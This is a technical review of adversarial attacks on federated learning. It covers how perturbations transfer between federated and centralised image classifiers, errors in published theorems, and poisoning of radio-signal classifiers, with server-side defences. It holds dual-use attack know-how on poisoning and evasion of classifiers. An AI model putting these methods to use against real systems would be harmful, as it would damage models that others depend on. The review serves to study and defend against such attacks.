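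The rows for adversarial training, in which the models learn from perturbed images with correct labels, show why comparing models at equal accuracy can mislead. The federated model leads by 13 points, but only because Li and colleagues stopped training the centralised one early. With full training, the centralised model was 8 points more accurate on clean images and 7 points more accurate on perturbed ones, which makes it the better finished system. The exception is the CNN, whose federated version had higher robust accuracy even after full training.

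Federated models were harder to fool than centralised ones when the perturbations came from a centralised source model, but easier to fool when the source was federated. Perturbations from a centralised ResNet50 fooled the federated target less often than the centralised one (71.94% against 91.48%), while those from a federated ResNet50 fooled it slightly more often (99.83% against 97.67%). The CNNs followed the same pattern, with transfer rates of 56.59% against the federated target and 68.19% against the centralised one from a centralised source, and 76.32% and 71.84% from a federated source.

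### What the theorems can support

Li and colleagues offer two theorems to explain their results. The first concerns R, the cosine between the input gradients of a centralised and a federated model, which is Demontis and colleagues' measure of alignment. They assume that a model's input gradient always points along its weight vector, as in logistic regression, so R becomes the cosine between the two models' weights. They also assume that the loss is a convex quadratic function of the weights, which a deep network's is not. The result is a lower bound:

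mean R ≥ 2μ(γ + T − 1)‖θ\*‖² / (4κ(B + C) + μ²γκD)

B = Σₖ pₖ²σₖ² + 6LΓ + 8(E − 1)²G²

C = 4E²G²/K

θ\* are the best centralised weights, D is the mean squared distance from them near the start of training, and T is the total number of gradient steps. Each client takes E steps between averages, and the server averages the weights of K clients. G² is an upper limit on the squared length of the gradients, σₖ² is the noise in client k's gradients, and pₖ is the client's share in the average. L and μ are upper and lower limits on the curvature of the loss, κ is L/μ, and γ is the larger of 8κ and E. Γ measures how much the clients' data differ, as the gap between the lowest loss one shared model can reach and the average of the lowest losses the clients could reach separately.

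More varied data increases Γ, which increases the denominator and lowers the bound. Li and colleagues interpret this as explaining the weaker transfer they saw with uneven data. They also compare federated training with centralised training, which they represent by E = 1 and K = 1. The terms in G² then add up to 4G². A federated client that makes five passes over 500 images in batches of 50 takes 50 steps. With ten clients in each average, the same terms add up to about 20,200G², so the bound is lower for the federated model.

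But a lower bound on the cosine doesn't determine the cosine itself. If the bounds for two models are 0.2 and 0.5, both cosines could be 0.9, or the model with the 0.2 bound could have the higher cosine.

The ordering of the bounds also fails when clients take one local step. With E = 1 and K = 10, the terms in G² total 0.4G² for the federated model and 4G² for the centralised one, so the federated model has the higher bound. With two or more local steps, the ordering holds for any number of clients, because the term 8(E − 1)²G² alone is at least 8G².

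Averaging more clients reduces C, which raises the bound, but in the experiments it lowered transfer. Because a cosine is the same in both directions, R can't explain why perturbations transferred from federated to centralised models 97.67% of the time but from centralised to federated models only 71.94% of the time.

The theorem itself also contains an error. The number of steps T appears only in the numerator, so the bound grows without limit as training continues, yet no cosine can exceed 1. The mistake comes from a proof step that treats (θ′ − θ\*)ᵀXᵀX(θ′ − θ\*) as at least ‖θ′‖‖θ\*‖, where θ′ are the federated weights and X is the data. With a single weight, XᵀX = 1, θ\* = 1 and θ′ = 1.1, the first quantity is 0.01 and the second is 1.1. The inequality fails whenever the two models are close, which is the case that matters most for transfer.

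The second theorem is sound but describes a different system. It considers n models trained on independent datasets and averages their outputs on an adversarial input x′:

mean ‖y − fₙ(x′)‖² = mean ‖y − f̄(x′)‖² + (1/n) · mean ‖f̄(x′) − f(x′)‖²

Here f is one trained model, fₙ is the average output of n such models, and f̄ is the output averaged over all possible training sets. The first term on the right is the error the models share, and the second is the variation between them, which shrinks as n grows. If the shared error is 0.3 and the variation is 0.2, the expected error is 0.5 for one model, 0.32 for the average of ten and 0.302 for the average of a hundred.

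FedAvg averages weights instead of outputs, and its clients' models are not independent because they start every round from the same model. Even for a true ensemble, averaging removes only the variation between models. If a perturbation exploits patterns that all the models have learned, the resulting error is part of the first term, which averaging doesn't reduce. The theorem is consistent with the observed fall in transfer with wider averaging, but it doesn't establish that averaging weights causes the fall.

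### Can clients read the model in deployed systems?

Attackers who can read the global weights don't need a substitute, and even an early copy of the weights would serve them well. Li and colleagues saved versions of the federated ResNet50 during training, which lasted about 75 epochs. Perturbations computed on the versions from epochs 20, 40 and 60 had transfer rates of 89.98%, 91.45% and 94.66% against the final model. (The same comparison lists 91.48% for an attack on the final weights themselves, which should be exactly 100%.)

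The assumption that clients can't read the weights was based on a Gboard system that Google has since replaced. In the old system, phones computed gradients, so each participating phone had to hold the current model. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, write that phone owners could inspect the programs on their devices "with substantial effort" to check the privacy protections. They don't discuss extracting weights, but an owner skilled enough to inspect those programs might also be able to extract the weights.

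In the new system, phones encrypt their training examples and upload them once. Google's servers then train the model inside trusted execution environments, areas of a processor that hardware isolates even from the machine's operator. Phones no longer compute gradients, so they don't need the intermediate models, and participants can't use early copies to attack models trained this way.

Gboard's finished language models run on users' phones, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024), and nothing about the new training system suggests that this has changed. Encryption in transit doesn't protect a model once it is running on the attacker's own hardware. Kun (2026), in *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption*, acknowledges that shipping proprietary AI to a device "risks leaking the model".

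Android may eventually protect models better. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes an isolated enclave on the phone that should stay secure even if an attacker takes over the operating system. Its stated purpose is to protect personal data, and running models inside it depends on "future integrations". For now, a skilled attacker with a phone can probably read Gboard's model, though an ordinary user can't easily do so.

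Daly and colleagues describe Meta's Papaya, which computes gradients on devices and combines them in trusted hardware on the server. This protects the clients' updates, but the model is still on the phone. Intel's OpenFL can run a client's training inside trusted hardware at the client's site, partly to keep the model secret.

Hospitals and banks usually run the training software on their own machines, where they can easily read the model. FLARE, NVIDIA's toolkit for such federations, sends the model to every client by default. NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI* describes an optional protection, still in technical preview, that keeps the weights inside a confidential virtual machine that even the site's administrators can't open. NVIDIA warns that checkpoints saved to disk may remain readable, and in its design notes it calls a confidential virtual machine on its own "insufficient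 to protect model IP". Unless a federation has adopted such protection, a malicious hospital can use its own copy of the model to attack, as in the experiments of Kim et al., Darzi et al. and Xiong et al. (2026).

The scale of phone federations also makes the substitute attack harder. For a Japanese Gboard model, Daly and colleagues collected 17.8 million uploads, so 3% of the participants would be about 534,000 phones. Each training round used data from 6,500 devices, far more than Li and colleagues' entire federation. A smaller share might be enough if the number of examples matters more, but Li and colleagues' experiments don't settle whether it does. Attackers could much more easily hold a tenth of the data in a federation of ten hospitals, but there they can usually read the weights, so they have little use for a substitute.

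## How differences in client data limit transfer

A malicious hospital that can read its own copy of the model still has to fool other hospitals' copies, which may have been trained on data from very different patients. Xiong and colleagues, in their August 2026 paper on attacks between FedProx clients, study how much this difference protects the other clients. They derive a limit on how far two clients' losses can differ on the same adversarial example, then attack federations with similar and dissimilar clients. The losses differed more when the clients' data was less similar, but undefended models still classified fewer than 1% of the perturbed images correctly in every setting.

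### From label mix to loss gap

The derivation starts by assuming that the loss on an adversarial example x′ changes by at most ι per unit of distance between two sets of weights:

|L(w_A, x′, y) − L(w_V, x′, y)| ≤ ι‖w_A − w_V‖

What remains is to limit the distance between the attacker's weights w_A and the victim's weights w_V. Let p_A(c) be the share of client A's images that belong to class c, and g_c(w) the average gradient of the loss with respect to the weights over images of that class. One FedProx step is then

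w_A ← w_A − η[Σ_c p_A(c)g_c(w_A) + μ(w_A − wₜ)].

Client V takes the same step with its own weights and label shares. Subtracting one client's updated model from the other's cancels the global model wₜ and leaves two sources of distance between them.

The first is the distance that already exists, because clients at different weights compute different gradients even on identical data. If the gradients change by at most γ per unit of weight distance, and ημ is at most 1, a step multiplies the existing distance by at most

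b = 1 + η(γ − μ).

The second is the difference in labels. At the same weights, the two clients' gradients differ by at most D·G, where G is the length of the longest class gradient and

D = Σ_c |p_V(c) − p_A(c)|.

D is 0 for clients with the same label mix and 2 for clients with no class in common. Each step adds at most ηDG to the distance. Both clients start the round from wₜ, so the distance starts at zero, and after m local steps

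‖w_A − w_V‖ ≤ ηD(G₍ₘ₋₁₎ + bG₍ₘ₋₂₎ + … + bᵐ⁻¹G₀).

Here Gᵢ is the longest class gradient at A's weights after i steps. Multiplying the right-hand side by ι gives the limit on the loss gap.

The argument closely follows *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018), which used it to bound the distance between a FedAvg model and a centrally trained one. Xiong and colleagues compare two clients instead and add FedProx's penalty.

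### One weight, two classes

Suppose 80% of A's images and 30% of V's show cats, and the rest show dogs. Then D = |0.3 − 0.8| + |0.7 − 0.2| = 1. The model has a single weight, w, which starts at 0 and is trained with a learning rate of 0.1. The loss is ½(w − 1)² on cats and ½(w + 1)² on dogs, so γ is 1.

At the start, the gradient is −1 for cats and +1 for dogs. A's average gradient is −0.6 and V's is +0.4, so without the penalty A moves to 0.06 and V to −0.04. The distance between them is 0.10, which equals the limit ηDG. The table continues the calculation with and without FedProx's penalty.

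| Local steps | Distance, μ = 0 | Limit, μ = 0 | Distance, μ = 1 | Limit, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.216 | 0.180 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.349 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 1.876 | 0.446 | 1.166 |

Without the penalty, A's weight approaches 0.6 and V's approaches −0.4, so they never end up more than 1 apart. The limit on their distance passes 1 at the seventh step and keeps growing. In a deep network, the limit can become too large to be a useful estimate. If γ is 10, η is 0.01 and μ is negligible, each step multiplies the existing distance by up to 1.1. Three passes over 5,000 images in batches of 50 take 300 steps, by the end of which the first step's contribution to the limit has grown more than a trillionfold.

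The penalty halves the final distance in this example, so by this reasoning it should make each client a better source model for attacks on the others. Xiong and colleagues did not vary μ to test this.

A could also attack with the global model that both clients received. After three steps without the penalty, V is 0.271 from A's trained copy but 0.108 from the received model. An attacker with unusual data can therefore avoid much of the distance its training creates by using the received model instead.

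### Errors in the printed theorem

In their printed theorem, Xiong and colleagues add ιηD to the sum of gradient terms, but in their derivation they multiply the two. With ι = 2, the example after three steps without the penalty gives a limit of about 0.70 if the terms are multiplied and 3.69 if they are added. The added version would still give 3.49 if both clients had the same label mix, so it could not support the conclusion that similar data leads to similar losses.

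They also write the label difference as the norm of Σ_c(p_V(c) − p_A(c)), without taking the absolute value of each class's difference. Both sets of shares add up to one, so this sum is always zero, as in the example, where it is −0.5 + 0.5. If the terms are multiplied, two clients would then always have identical weights, which is false after the first training step. They clearly mean the sum of absolute differences, which they use in their experiments. Zhao and colleagues get both the absolute differences and the multiplication right.

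Even with the corrected formula, the derivation has a limitation. It uses the same class gradient g_c for both clients, which assumes that their images of a class, such as cats, come from the same distribution and that each client has unlimited images. Two hospitals with the same share of tumours but different scanners would have D = 0, and so would two clients that each have 250 images of every class but not the same images. The theorem predicts no gap in either case, although the clients' models would diverge. The derivation also covers only plain gradient steps, while the experiments train with momentum of 0.9.

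### What a loss gap can show

Xiong and colleagues report that attacks transfer less well as the distance between clients grows. They call transferability and distance "positively correlated", which can be confusing because they define transferability as the loss gap, and a larger gap means worse transfer.

The gap between two losses is also a poor guide to whether an attack works unless the losses themselves are known. The usual cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct label. With ten classes, a loss above ln 10, or about 2.3, guarantees an error, because the correct label then has a probability below 10% and some other label must have a higher one. A loss below ln 2, or about 0.69, guarantees a correct answer.

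| Attacker's loss | Victim's loss | Gap | Which models err |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | Neither |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | Both |
| 12 | 5 | 7 | Both |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | Both |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Attacker's only |

Only one victim model resists a successful attack, and its gap is smaller than those of two victims that fail to resist. In the fourth row, the victim does worse than the attacker's own model, yet the large gap counts as poor transfer.

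By the theorem, two clients whose weights are close must have similar losses, so an example that badly fools one will fool the other. The losses can also be similar when the weights are far apart, because the theorem then allows any gap from zero up to a large limit. *Model Merging* (2026) gives an extreme example in which reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, leaves its outputs unchanged but can greatly change its weights. Clients that start each round from the same weights are unlikely to end up as reordered copies of each other, but the example shows that a large distance between clients' weights does not prove that adversarial examples will fail to transfer.

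*TRS* (2021) derives upper and lower limits on the probability that an adversarial example transfers between two models, and both limits rise with the similarity of the models' loss gradients. A defender would need the upper limit, so low gradient similarity is better evidence of protection than a large distance between weights.

### Attacks on undefended clients

Xiong and colleagues trained VGG11 and the larger WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Their federations had 10 or 100 clients, and either 80% or all of them took part in each of 400 rounds. For the non-IID runs, they drew the label shares from a Dirichlet distribution with a concentration of 0.1, 0.5 or 1. Lower values make the clients' label mixes more uneven.

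The attacker used its local model to compute perturbations with four attacks, each with a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. One was the Basic Iterative Method, which is PGD without the random start, and the other three added momentum or varied the inputs. The stated step size is 2, presumably out of 255, so a pixel value can reach its limit in four steps. That left most of the 100 steps for refining the perturbation, unlike in the Darzi timing test, where PGD was underpowered.

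The table gives accuracy on clean images.

| Dataset and network | IID clients | Non-IID clients |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 94.49% | 87.01% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 88.67% | 75.56% |
| SVHN, VGG11 | 97.78% | 95.34% |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 96.50% | 92.45% |

All four attacks reduced accuracy to below 1% in all eight cases. Uneven data lowered accuracy for ordinary users by 2 to 13 points but did not measurably weaken the attacks. Clients also made three local passes per round in the non-IID runs and one in the IID runs, so both the label differences and the extra local training should have made their models differ more. Xiong and colleagues write that attacks were slightly less effective on undefended non-IID models, but their tables can't show this because every entry is "< 1".

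They tested the theorem separately by comparing the label distance D with the loss gap. Spearman's correlation was above 0.4 on one dataset and above 0.5 on the other, with p-values close to zero. The direction agrees with the theory, but label distance accounts for only about 16% to 25% of the variation in the gaps' ranks. If each data point is a pair of clients, the p-values overstate the evidence, because every client appears in many pairs and the points are therefore not independent.

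Both results can be true because a rank correlation doesn't depend on the size of the losses. If more distant victims have a loss of 8 instead of 12, the gap grows steadily with distance, but every victim still gives the wrong answer. Distance would start to protect a victim only if it lowered the loss to about 2.3 or less.

Xiong and colleagues also report that attack success fell drastically as the distance between the two clients' weights grew. This is harder to reconcile with their tables, because success can't have varied much in federations where accuracy under attack was always below 1%. The plots of success against distance therefore probably include models further apart than those in the tables. Xiong and colleagues don't say which settings produced the plots, or which number of clients and Dirichlet value they used for the non-IID tables, so it is unclear how far apart two clients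 have to be before an attack of this strength starts to fail.

### Why separate training protects more than uneven labels

FedProx clients differ in their data but share a network and start each round from the same weights. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, a September 2026 study, used 60 detectors of manipulated images to test which similarities between source and target help transfer, with 3,540 ordered pairs for each attack. Transfer was associated with compatible training data, but also with sharing the exact network, the architecture family and the pretraining.

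Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, tested how attacks transfer between models that don't share starting weights. They trained several CIFAR-10 models separately, averaged their outputs and attacked the combined system with perturbations from ten other models, using a budget of 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy at the paper's default learning rate.

| Models combined | Each trained on all data | Separate IID parts | Separate non-IID parts |
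|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 7% | 21% |
| 5 | 0% | 45% | 47% |
| 7 | 0% | 63% | 64% |

Training each model on its own part of the data gave much more protection once there were five or more models. Making those parts uneven added 14 points with three models but almost nothing with five or seven. The label mixes were only mildly uneven (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9), so a stronger imbalance might have mattered more. Still, most of the protection came from training different models on different images, but FedProx removes much of that separation whenever the server averages the clients' weights.

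Li and colleagues also found that uneven data reduced transfer when the attacker was a former participant, but their attacker had only a centrally trained substitute model. An attacker inside a FedProx federation receives a model that already reflects the other clients' data.

### Label overlap as a predictor

Even among separately trained models, shared labels do not reliably predict transfer. In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) gave the source and target models the same architecture but varied how many classes and training images they shared. They measured attack success as the drop in the target's accuracy on the shared classes. The table shows how strongly success correlated with each kind of overlap.

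| Dataset | Shared classes | Shared training images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |

On CIFAR-100, attacks tended to succeed more often when the models had fewer classes in common. Results on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet also varied more between runs when the overlap was small, so an attacker would have struggled to predict how likely an attack was to succeed. The perturbation budget was 0.3, almost ten times that of Xiong and colleagues, which makes the results difficult to compare directly.

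Richards and colleagues also reduced this uncertainty with an attack that hides a random selection of the source model's class outputs, computes the perturbation, and averages the results over 100 such selections at every step. Success then barely depended on the number of shared classes. A client that lacks some of its victim's classes might be able to use the same method, though it would require much more computation.

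A single distance also does not show which classes are at risk. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) trained two-class image models with class balances from 50:50 to 20:80 and used each as both source and target. A mismatch in balance could severely reduce transfer, but the effect depended on the class under attack. In the task of telling men from women with a 20:80 split, attacks easily got images of the rarer class classified as the common one, while the reverse was extremely hard. They allowed visible perturbations, so smaller ones may behave differently.

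If the same pattern holds in a federation, a hospital whose training scans are 80% healthy would be more likely to miss a tumour in a perturbed scan than to detect one in a perturbed healthy scan. D cannot reflect this difference, because its value is the same for both kinds of error and no matter which client attacks.

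## Radio receivers that train on perturbed signals

In the attacks described so far, clients trained honestly and perturbed inputs afterwards. In *How Potent are Evasion Attacks for Poisoning Federated Learning-Based Signal Classifiers?*, Wang, Sahay and Brinton (2023) instead had some clients train on perturbed inputs, so that the global model would make mistakes on unperturbed ones. This uses evasion attacks to poison training, and Kumar, Mitra and Mohan (2024) call it "evasion data poisoning" in *Revamping Federated Learning Security from a Defender's Perspective*. Wang, Sahay and Brinton call it model poisoning, but their attackers change only data, which the survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) would class as data poisoning.

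Wang, Sahay and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning Based Signal Classifiers*, repeated the attack with a larger network and added a defence. Their June 2023 version uses only FGSM. The 2025 journal version adds PGD and a different way of detecting attackers.

### The task and the federation

A modulation is a scheme for encoding information in a radio wave by varying its strength, frequency or phase. BPSK, for example, switches between two phases, and 8PSK between eight. A receiver that can recognise the modulation of an unknown signal can help manage crowded airwaves.

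The data come from RadioML2016.10a, a standard benchmark generated with the GNU Radio software. Each example has 128 time samples of two numbers each, or 256 values, and belongs to one of ten modulations. The signal-to-noise ratio is 10 decibels (dB), which means the signal has ten times the power of the background noise.

Ten devices train a small convolutional network on 45,000 signals, and the server tests the global model on another 15,000. Each device has 4,500 signals covering all ten modulations in the IID runs, and about as many covering only three modulations in the non-IID runs. All the devices train on unperturbed data for 25 rounds, then three of them (30%) switch to perturbed data.

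### One poisoned round

A poisoned round goes as follows:

1. The server sends the global model wₜ to all ten devices.
2. Each attacker uses wₜ to compute a perturbation for each of its own signals. It adds the perturbation and keeps the correct label.
3. The attackers train from wₜ on the perturbed signals, while the seven honest devices train from wₜ on clean ones.
4. The server averages all ten local models to get wₜ₊₁.

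Suppose one of the model's weights starts at 0.50. Seven honest devices move it to 0.54, and three attackers move it to 0.40. With equal amounts of data, the new global value is 0.7 × 0.54 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.498, so the attackers have more than cancelled the honest devices' progress. In the next round, the attackers start again from their clean signals and compute new perturbations using wₜ₊₁.

The attackers could also multiply their weights by a factor before uploading them, but Wang, Sahay and Brinton set this factor to 1 to isolate the effect of the data. The attackers therefore upload models trained in the ordinary way on altered signals.

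### FGSM without the sign

The perturbation that Wang, Sahay and Brinton call FGSM does not use the sign of the gradient. It is

δ = √P · ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₂,

where P is the largest power the perturbation may have, measured as its squared L2 norm. This step, the best one under an L2 budget, changes each value in proportion to its gradient. If a signal had two values with gradients 12 and 5 and P were 1, the normalised step would be (0.92, 0.38) and would raise the loss by about 13. A sign step of the same power would be (0.71, 0.71) and raise it by about 12.

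(The printed cross-entropy loss lacks its minus sign. Read literally, the attack would make the signals easier to classify, and ordinary training would make the model worse.)

Wang, Sahay and Brinton use large perturbation budgets, 8.1 dB above the background noise for high power and 6.7 dB for low power. Since the noise has a tenth of the signal's power, these perturbations have 65% and 47% of the signal's power. By comparison, changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 makes a perturbation with about 0.4% of the image's power if the root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5.

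Wang, Sahay and Brinton call the perturbations imperceptible because plots of the perturbed signals look like plots of signals with equally strong random noise. But a high-power perturbation is 6.5 times as strong as the noise already present. If it is uncorrelated with the signal, it lowers the effective signal-to-noise ratio from 10 dB to about 1.3 dB. Someone inspecting the data who knew what quality to expect could notice the drop, but the server never sees the data.

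### How much accuracy the global model lost

The comparison attacks add random noise of the same power or give signals the wrong labels. The table shows the approximate accuracy loss on clean test signals, in percentage points, when three of ten clients are attackers. The figures for noise and flipped labels come from subtracting the reported differences.

| Data and power | Version | Gradient perturbation | Random noise | Flipped labels |
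|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID, high | January 2023 | 31 | 14 | 5 |
| IID, high | June 2023 | 31 | 11 | 1 |
| IID, low | January 2023 | 23 | 8 | 7 |
| IID, low | June 2023 | 19 | 8 | 5 |
| Non-IID, high | January 2023 | 17 | 13 | 4 |
| Non-IID, high | June 2023 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| Non-IID, low | January 2023 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Non-IID, low | June 2023 | 18 | 9 | 9 |

Gradient perturbations did the most damage in every row. Label flipping uses no perturbation, so its results should be the same at high and low power, but the calculated losses differ by up to 4 points. Gaps of that size elsewhere in the table, such as the 4 points between gradient perturbations and noise in the January non-IID test, are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

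Damage grew roughly in proportion to the attackers' share of the devices. In the January paper's IID test at high power, the model lost 11 points with one attacker and 31 with three. At low power, it lost 8 and 23 points. When four attackers were among 25 devices instead of ten, the IID loss fell from over 30 points to 10 in the January paper and to 17 in the June version.

In the June version of Wang, Sahay and Brinton's paper, most of the apparent resilience of non-IID federations comes from their lower accuracy before the attack. The paper concludes that these federations are more resilient because an attacker with three modulations can damage the model's knowledge of only those three. Without attackers, accuracy was 63% for IID data and 49% for non-IID data. The high-power attack removed 49% of the IID model's accuracy and 45% of the non-IID model's. The low-power attack removed 30% of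 the IID model's accuracy and 37% of the non-IID model's.

### What PGD added

The 2025 version compares FGSM with PGD using perturbations at 8 dB, or 63% of the signal's power. On IID data, PGD lowered accuracy 8% more than FGSM, 25% more than noise and 34% more than flipped labels. On non-IID data, where each device now had five modulations, the figures were 7%, 20% and 28%.

These are almost certainly percentage points. Elsewhere in the same version, Wang and colleagues describe the difference between accuracies of 74.1% and 73.1% as 1%. In the June version, they describe a fall from 63% to about 28% as "over 34%", which is a relative loss of 55%.

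Their PGD takes Q steps, each of length √P/Q along the normalised gradient. The steps add up to √P only if they all point the same way, so the perturbation is never stronger than FGSM's and is weaker whenever the gradient changes direction between steps. With Q = 2, for instance, perpendicular steps would use only half the allowed power. PGD's advantage must therefore come from better directions.

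Wang and colleagues do not state Q, so the exact amount of computation needed to gain the extra 7 or 8 points is unknown. An honest device computes one gradient per signal in each local pass. With one pass per round, an FGSM attacker computes two, one for the perturbation and one for training. A ten-step PGD attacker would compute 11, 5.5 times as many as with FGSM. The attacker would have to repeat this every round because the global model keeps changing.

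Whether PGD's extra gradient computations are worthwhile depends on what limits the attacker. In the January IID test at high power, each additional FGSM attacker lowered the global model's accuracy by about 10 points, so PGD's gain is slightly smaller than the effect of compromising one more device. An attacker who can't compromise another device may still want that gain. PGD may not be worthwhile on slow receivers, though, because the server might leave out devices that respond late.

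### Why correct labels did not prevent the damage

Adversarial training also uses perturbed inputs with correct labels, but as a defence. *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* (2024) applies it to this same task, along with softer training labels and a rule for rejecting suspicious signals. Something other than the correctly labelled perturbations must therefore explain why the radio federation lost so much accuracy.

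Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, suggest that the effect of training on perturbed images depends on whether the perturbations stay fixed. They perturbed every CIFAR-10 training image once, using 250 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255, and kept the correct labels. New ResNet-18 networks trained on these images classified only 6.25% of clean test images correctly, less than the 10% expected from guessing. Random noise with the same budget left accuracy at 90.52%, compared with 94.56% for clean training. FGSM also made effective poisons, though PGD made stronger ones.

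Their explanation fits Ilyas and colleagues' finding that perturbations contain features of another class. Training on a dog image with cat features and the label "dog" is then much like training on a mislabelled cat. When Fowl and colleagues relabelled the images with the wrong classes the original network had predicted, training worked almost as well as on clean images. Random noise carries no such features, which may be why it also did less harm in the radio experiments.

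Adversarial training avoids this problem by recomputing the perturbations as the model changes, so the model cannot rely on one fixed set of misleading features and has to classify correctly across a region around each input. But the radio attackers also generate new perturbations every round, so fixed perturbations can't be the main reason for the damage they cause.

The share of perturbed data cannot explain it alone either. Mądry and colleagues trained only on perturbed images and still reached 87.3% accuracy on clean ones, while just 30% of the radio federation's data was perturbed.

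The perturbation budget is the most likely explanation. At 65% of the signal's power, a perturbation can hide much of what distinguishes one modulation from another, and a model that learns from such signals may learn little about clean ones. The results at other powers support this, as attacks in the 2025 version at 0 dB, or 10% of the signal's power, left the undefended model's predictions close to those of a model without attackers.

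A perturbation that weak is still enough for evasion. In *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (2024), gradient perturbations at 0 dB reduced an undefended network's accuracy to below 2% on seven of nine modulations. The networks and signal conditions may differ, but poisoning seems to require a much larger perturbation than evasion.

Wang, Sahay and Brinton blame overfitting to the perturbed signals. This can happen through what Kurakin and colleagues called label leaking. The attacker computes each perturbation from the correct label, so a model can learn to infer the label from the perturbation and rely less on the signal. Clean signals lack that clue. However, label leaking is mainly a problem with one-step attacks, and PGD did more damage here, so label leaking is probably not the whole explanation.

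Averaging may make poisoning more damaging than it is in central training. When Fowl and colleagues poisoned only part of a training set, the resulting models did about as well as if the poisoned images had been removed. Removing attackers made a much larger difference in the radio federation. With IID data and three attackers, the June version's defence reached 60.44% by filtering devices, while the undefended model fell to about 32%. One possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that a central model trains on clean and poisoned examples together and can learn to handle both, whereas an attacker's local model trains only on perturbed signals between averages, and the server then mixes its weights into the shared model.

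### Detecting the attackers

The server can still test the models that the devices upload. In the June version, the server keeps 5,000 clean, labelled signals, more than any single device holds. It measures each uploaded model's accuracy on these signals and discards the model if its accuracy is too far below that of the last global model. The allowed gap is 20% of the global model's accuracy for IID data and 40% for non-IID data.

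The margin has to be wide for non-IID data because an honest device may lose accuracy on the modulations it lacks. If it could classify only its own three, its accuracy on all ten would be at most 30%. With a global accuracy of 49%, the threshold is 29.4%, just low enough to keep a device that scores 30%.

With three attackers, this defence reached 60.44% on IID data and 35.22% on non-IID data, compared with 63% and 49% without attackers. Taking the median of each weight across devices reached only 37.13% on IID data and 19.35% on non-IID data. By these figures, the median did worse on non-IID data than no defence, which would leave about 27%. Yet Wang and colleagues also describe the median as improving on the undefended model by about 2 points. All the results are averages of only three runs.

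The 2025 version compares the models' logits, the raw scores that a network gives each class before converting them into probabilities. The server runs every uploaded model on the reserve signals and computes the 1-Wasserstein distance between each pair of models' logits. This distance is the smallest average amount that one set of values must move to match the other. The server then sets a threshold that changes over time, leaves out the models from devices it judges to be attackers, and averages the remaining models.

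Wang and colleagues compared this method with four others. The trimmed mean drops the most extreme values of each weight before averaging. The two Union methods first discard models that do badly on the reserve data, then take a median (UnionM) or trimmed mean (UnionT). In the table, an informed server knows the number of attackers and when they start. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Defence | IID, informed | Non-IID, informed | IID, uninformed | Non-IID, uninformed |
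|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 65.1 | 48.1 | 40.1 | 25.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 63.8 | 48.0 | 40.6 | 27.7 |
| UnionM | 73.0 | 57.7 | 51.6 | 33.0 |
| UnionT | 73.1 | 56.9 | 52.1 | 39.2 |
| Logit comparison | 74.1 | 62.5 | 74.1 | 62.5 |

The new method needs neither piece of information, so its results don't change. Its lead over rival methods that have this information is 1.0 point on IID data and 4.8 points on non-IID data, less than the "at least 6%" in the abstract. The lead grows to 22 and 23 points when the rivals lack the information, mostly because they aren't given the attack's start time. But a server can take a median from the first round without knowing the start time, so the larger lead depends on how the experiment models the missing information.

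At high attack power, the method wrongly excluded none of the seven honest devices in the IID runs and an average of 0.3% in the non-IID runs. As PGD's power fell, the non-IID rate rose to 7.9% at 4 dB and 12.6% at 0 dB. Weak poisoning is harder to distinguish from unusual data, although it also does less harm.

The server's reserve data matters more. With 500 reserve signals covering eight modulations, the false-positive rate for non-IID data under a high-power attack was 0.3%, but with only four modulations it was 34%, or more than two of the seven honest devices. A server therefore needs clean examples of nearly every kind of signal its clients might receive, which may be hard to get when the clients' data is private.

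Wang and colleagues also let attackers use different methods and powers at once, or switch at random each round. The logit comparison stayed ahead by at least 3 points on non-IID data but only matched the Union methods on IID data, at about 73%. These attackers varied their perturbations but didn't try to make their models' logits resemble those of honest devices, so the tests don't show how well the method would work against an attacker who understands it.

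The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* lists this detector among defences against evasion. But it detects poisoned models, so it can't stop evasion.

### Other poisoned training data

*Attacking Modulation Recognition with Adversarial Federated Learning in Cognitive Radio-Enabled IoT*, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, describes another poisoning attack on radio classifiers. The attack combines poisoned training data with conventional signal interference.

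Some of the latest work generates or relabels training data instead of adding gradient perturbations to correctly labelled examples. In *PCDM* (May 2026), Sun, Chen and colleagues had malicious clients generate poisoned examples with a diffusion model. They report more damage to the global model than earlier attacks caused, with fewer of the statistical anomalies that servers look for. *PoiCGAN* (2026) changes features and labels together, on the grounds that poisons with correct labels are often too weak to cause the specific error an attacker wants.

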